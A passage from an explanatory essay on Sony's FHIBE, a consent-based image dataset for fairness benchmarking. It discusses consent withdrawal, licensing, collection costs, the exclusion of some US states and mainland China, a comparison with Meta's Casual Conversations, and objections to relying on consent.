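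A participant's withdrawal does not affect publications, software or other technology already derived from her data, and the consent form told her so. The ban on training limits the effect of this exception. A company that has tested a finished model on her pictures keeps a score to which she contributed, but the model has learned nothing from her face. However, developers may have trained a tool for reducing bias on her pictures, and they would not have to retrain it.

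Sony records who downloads the dataset but does not track how they use it, so it can email users to tell them to delete a picture but cannot confirm that they have. If a user has broken the terms by passing on a copy, the recipient will not get the email. This is still a great improvement on the silent withdrawal of Duke MTMC.

Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* (2026) show how much control a custom licence provides. When Sony moved FHIBE to the Mozilla Data Collective in October 2026, it ended the licence of everyone who had downloaded the dataset from Sony's website and told them to delete all their copies, though they could get it again from Mozilla. A photographer who had used CC BY 4.0 could not have ended people's licences and made them delete their copies in this way.

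The move also makes withdrawal depend on a second organisation. To notify users, someone needs an up-to-date list of them, but Sony says only that it "may receive" information about downloads from Mozilla.

### What consent cost

The pictures cost Sony about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years.

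| Cost per unit | Collection only | Collection and fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture received (28,703) | $10.75 | $26.43 |
| Picture released (10,318) | $29.90 | $73.51 |
| Person in the released dataset (1,981) | $156 | $383 |

Xiang and colleagues give a figure of $10.75. A curator planning a similar dataset should budget closer to $30, because Sony also paid for the pictures it rejected.

At $29.90 each, ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would cost about $38 million and need roughly 246,000 participants. This estimate assumes the same price, rejection rate and number of pictures per person, and leaves out fixed costs and staff. If no pictures were rejected, the cost would fall to about $14 million. A larger project might get lower prices or recruit more efficiently, but it might also run out of willing people in the groups hardest to reach. The estimate is probably too high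 for a simple object dataset, because FHIBE's participants and annotators described each picture in great detail.

Most of that money would also be unnecessary, because only about 17% of ImageNet's pictures show a face. A curator could buy 218,000 pictures of consenting people for about $6.5 million and fill the rest of the dataset with pictures of objects. GeoDE, a set of 61,940 such object pictures from around the world, cost $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, the other 1.06 million would cost about $1.1 million. The 32,000 COCO pictures that the PASS team used to teach a network about bodies would cost less than $1 million to replace.

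These sums are affordable for a large technology company, though not for most universities. But LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries would cost about $175 billion at FHIBE's rate, or about $35 billion if only a fifth of them showed people.

### Who could not take part

Sony excluded people living in California, Illinois, Washington, Texas, mainland China and countries under US sanctions. More than a quarter of the US population lives in those four states. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states or mainland China.

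The four states were probably left out because of biometric privacy law. Andrews and colleagues, who include several of FHIBE's creators, name the same four when they advise curators not to find bystanders with automated tools that need biometric identifiers. Signed consent should in principle have satisfied the Illinois act, but a mistake in the paperwork could cost at least $1,000 per person there, more than six times what Sony spent collecting each participant's pictures. A fifth of the pictures failed the check on forms, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised excluding these states.

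Andrews and colleagues note that mainland China's Personal Information Protection Law requires individual consent for biometric data. Sony was already asking for consent, so it may instead have been concerned about China's restrictions on sending personal data abroad.

Sony did accept participants from the EU, despite its strict privacy law, and designed its forms to comply with the GDPR. Xiang and colleagues believe that FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include consenting people from the EU. Still, it is odd that people in Illinois, who have some of the strongest rights over their faces, could not volunteer for one of the most carefully made datasets. Developers may never find out from FHIBE that a model works badly for some group in the excluded states.

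Sony also left out children. Xiang told AIhub that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but would also have raised complicated questions of privacy and rights. As a result, nobody can use FHIBE to test whether a face detector misses children, a weakness that the CommonPool audit had suggested.

### Casual Conversations and other datasets with consent

FHIBE was not the first dataset of this kind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already made two called Casual Conversations, in which paid participants talk to a camera. Xiang and colleagues compare them with FHIBE:

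| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 |
| Places | 81 countries or areas | Five US cities | Seven countries |
| Share from Africa | 44.7% | None | None |
| Share from Europe | 4.4% | None | None |
| Visual variety (Vendi score) | 69.6 | 28.7 | 41.9 |

The Vendi score measures how much the pictures in a collection differ from one another. FHIBE scores well because people photographed themselves outdoors, at work and with friends, whereas Meta's participants mostly faced the camera indoors with only their head and shoulders visible. Meta's videos are better for testing how a model handles speech or moving faces. Sony chose the measures in this comparison, and Meta's dataset has more people.

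According to Xiang and colleagues, the second version of Casual Conversations is described as consent-based, but without details of how Meta obtained the consent. The curators of Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels, explained how they had asked for consent, but AI development was not among the purposes they gave. Participants may therefore have given informed consent to photographs documenting how families live, but not to the use of those photographs to train a model.

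Asking people also improved the data. Curators of scraped datasets have to guess people's age, gender or ancestry from a picture, while FHIBE's participants reported these details themselves. Using FHIBE, the Sony team found that three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. It traced much of the difference to hairstyles, which varied more within that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. Developers had trained two of the three models on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset collected without consent.

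The scraped datasets in the comparison were more varied than FHIBE, with Vendi scores of 86 to 151. FHIBE's subjects tend to stand near the middle of the frame, close to the camera, and models often did better on them than on scraped pictures. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model will work in a crowded street.

### The recommendations FHIBE put into practice

Andrews and colleagues had set out most of the rules behind FHIBE two years earlier. They recommend that curators write a statement of the dataset's purpose before collecting any data. They suggest that other researchers review this statement in advance, so that the curators cannot later change the purpose to fit the data they collected. They also advise against reusing datasets made for other purposes.

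They recommend asking for consent in plain language, because few people understand AI well, and giving participants a simple way to withdraw it without internet access. Curators should record where each participant lives to know which privacy laws apply. They should also remove bystanders' whole bodies as well as their faces, and have people check the software's work. Participants should describe themselves, with room to answer in their own words, and curators should publish especially sensitive details only in aggregate. Pay should be above the local minimum wage and reflect the difficulty of the task.

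FHIBE follows nearly all of this, but Andrews and colleagues also propose two more ambitious ways for participants to keep control. One is dynamic consent, in which people use an online account to accept or refuse particular uses as they come up. The other is a board or charitable trust of participants that decides who may use the data. FHIBE offers what they consider the minimum, a way to withdraw. The woman in Nairobi can stay in the dataset or leave it, but she cannot allow universities to use her pictures while refusing companies.

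Either proposal would have made FHIBE harder to run, since tens of thousands of requests to approve individual studies would tire most participants. A board seems more practical because a few people could examine unusual requests for everyone else. It could also have considered the move to Mozilla beforehand.

### Arguments against relying on consent

Some critics doubt that anyone can give informed consent to a public dataset, because nobody can foresee how people will use it. For example, a participant can understand Sony's warning about deepfakes in general terms without being able to judge how likely it is that someone will make a fake video of her in ten years' time, or how it would affect her life. Daniel Solove's objection about hidden inferences also applies.

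Participants do not have to predict every use of their pictures if the curator forbids most uses and lets them withdraw when something worries them. These protections work well with companies that obey contracts, but they do little against someone making deepfakes, who will ignore the terms and keep the pictures. Sony took the honest course with that risk by telling people about it beforehand and letting them decline.

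The objection to payment is that money can make a risky offer hard to refuse. About 71.5% of FHIBE's pictures come from lower-middle-income countries, and the median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time. Six pictures cost Sony about $65 in total, so a typical participant probably received less than that. Even that amount can be more than a week's minimum wage in some of the countries where participants lived. Andrews and colleagues themselves warn that people in economic need may see payment as an inducement.

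Low pay would not be fairer, because it would attract the same people and give them less while a company worth billions kept the difference. The size of the payment matters less than whether people can refuse or leave without losing anything they depend on. Sony's policy of letting participants keep their money after withdrawing helps, as does its ban on rewards for recruiting others. Neither helps someone who needed the money so badly that they never considered the risks. An ethics board could reasonably ask for interviews with a few participants afterwards to find out how they decided.

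A third argument is that a dataset built from volunteers will have few pictures of people who seldom volunteer. The supplementary tables of *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* list 6,057 pictures for people aged 18 to 29 but only 484 for those aged 60 or over, and 5,249 for African ancestry but 96 for Oceanian ancestry. When the team divided people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, half of the 1,234 groups had nine pictures or fewer. For many of these groups, a developer could not tell real bias from chance.

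The gaps in the dataset are unlikely to be random. Participants needed some English, a digital camera or phone, and access to a vendor's platform. Andrews and colleagues mention that African Americans have historical reasons to distrust medical research, and that some women face social stigma if they are photographed. A dataset of volunteers will tend to miss people who have reasons like these to refuse, and software may then work less well for them.

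Scraping also misses people. Only 3.0% of the pictures in COCO and 1.7% of those in MIAP, a scraped dataset that researchers use to test for bias, come from Africa, compared with 44.7% in FHIBE. A curator who asks for consent can see which groups are missing and recruit more of them. Sony tried this, although paying more for people from scarce groups attracted fraud. It would be wrong to fill the gaps by scraping pictures of the people most likely to have refused. Working with organisations those people trust, and giving them a say in how the data is used, would be slower but more likely to succeed.

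The most practical objection is that developers cannot collect the billions of pictures used to train the largest models with consent. Andrews and colleagues propose that universities and smaller companies share the costs through consortia, and that funders move money away from methods that need enormous amounts of data. Xiang told AIhub that researchers might "meet in the middle" by learning to train on smaller datasets while making careful collection cheaper. A large company can already afford to collect pictures with consent for testing and for training on narrow tasks such as recognising body poses, but not for training a general image generator. A developer who wants to build a generator without scraped pictures of people would have to accept a model trained on far fewer pictures of people.
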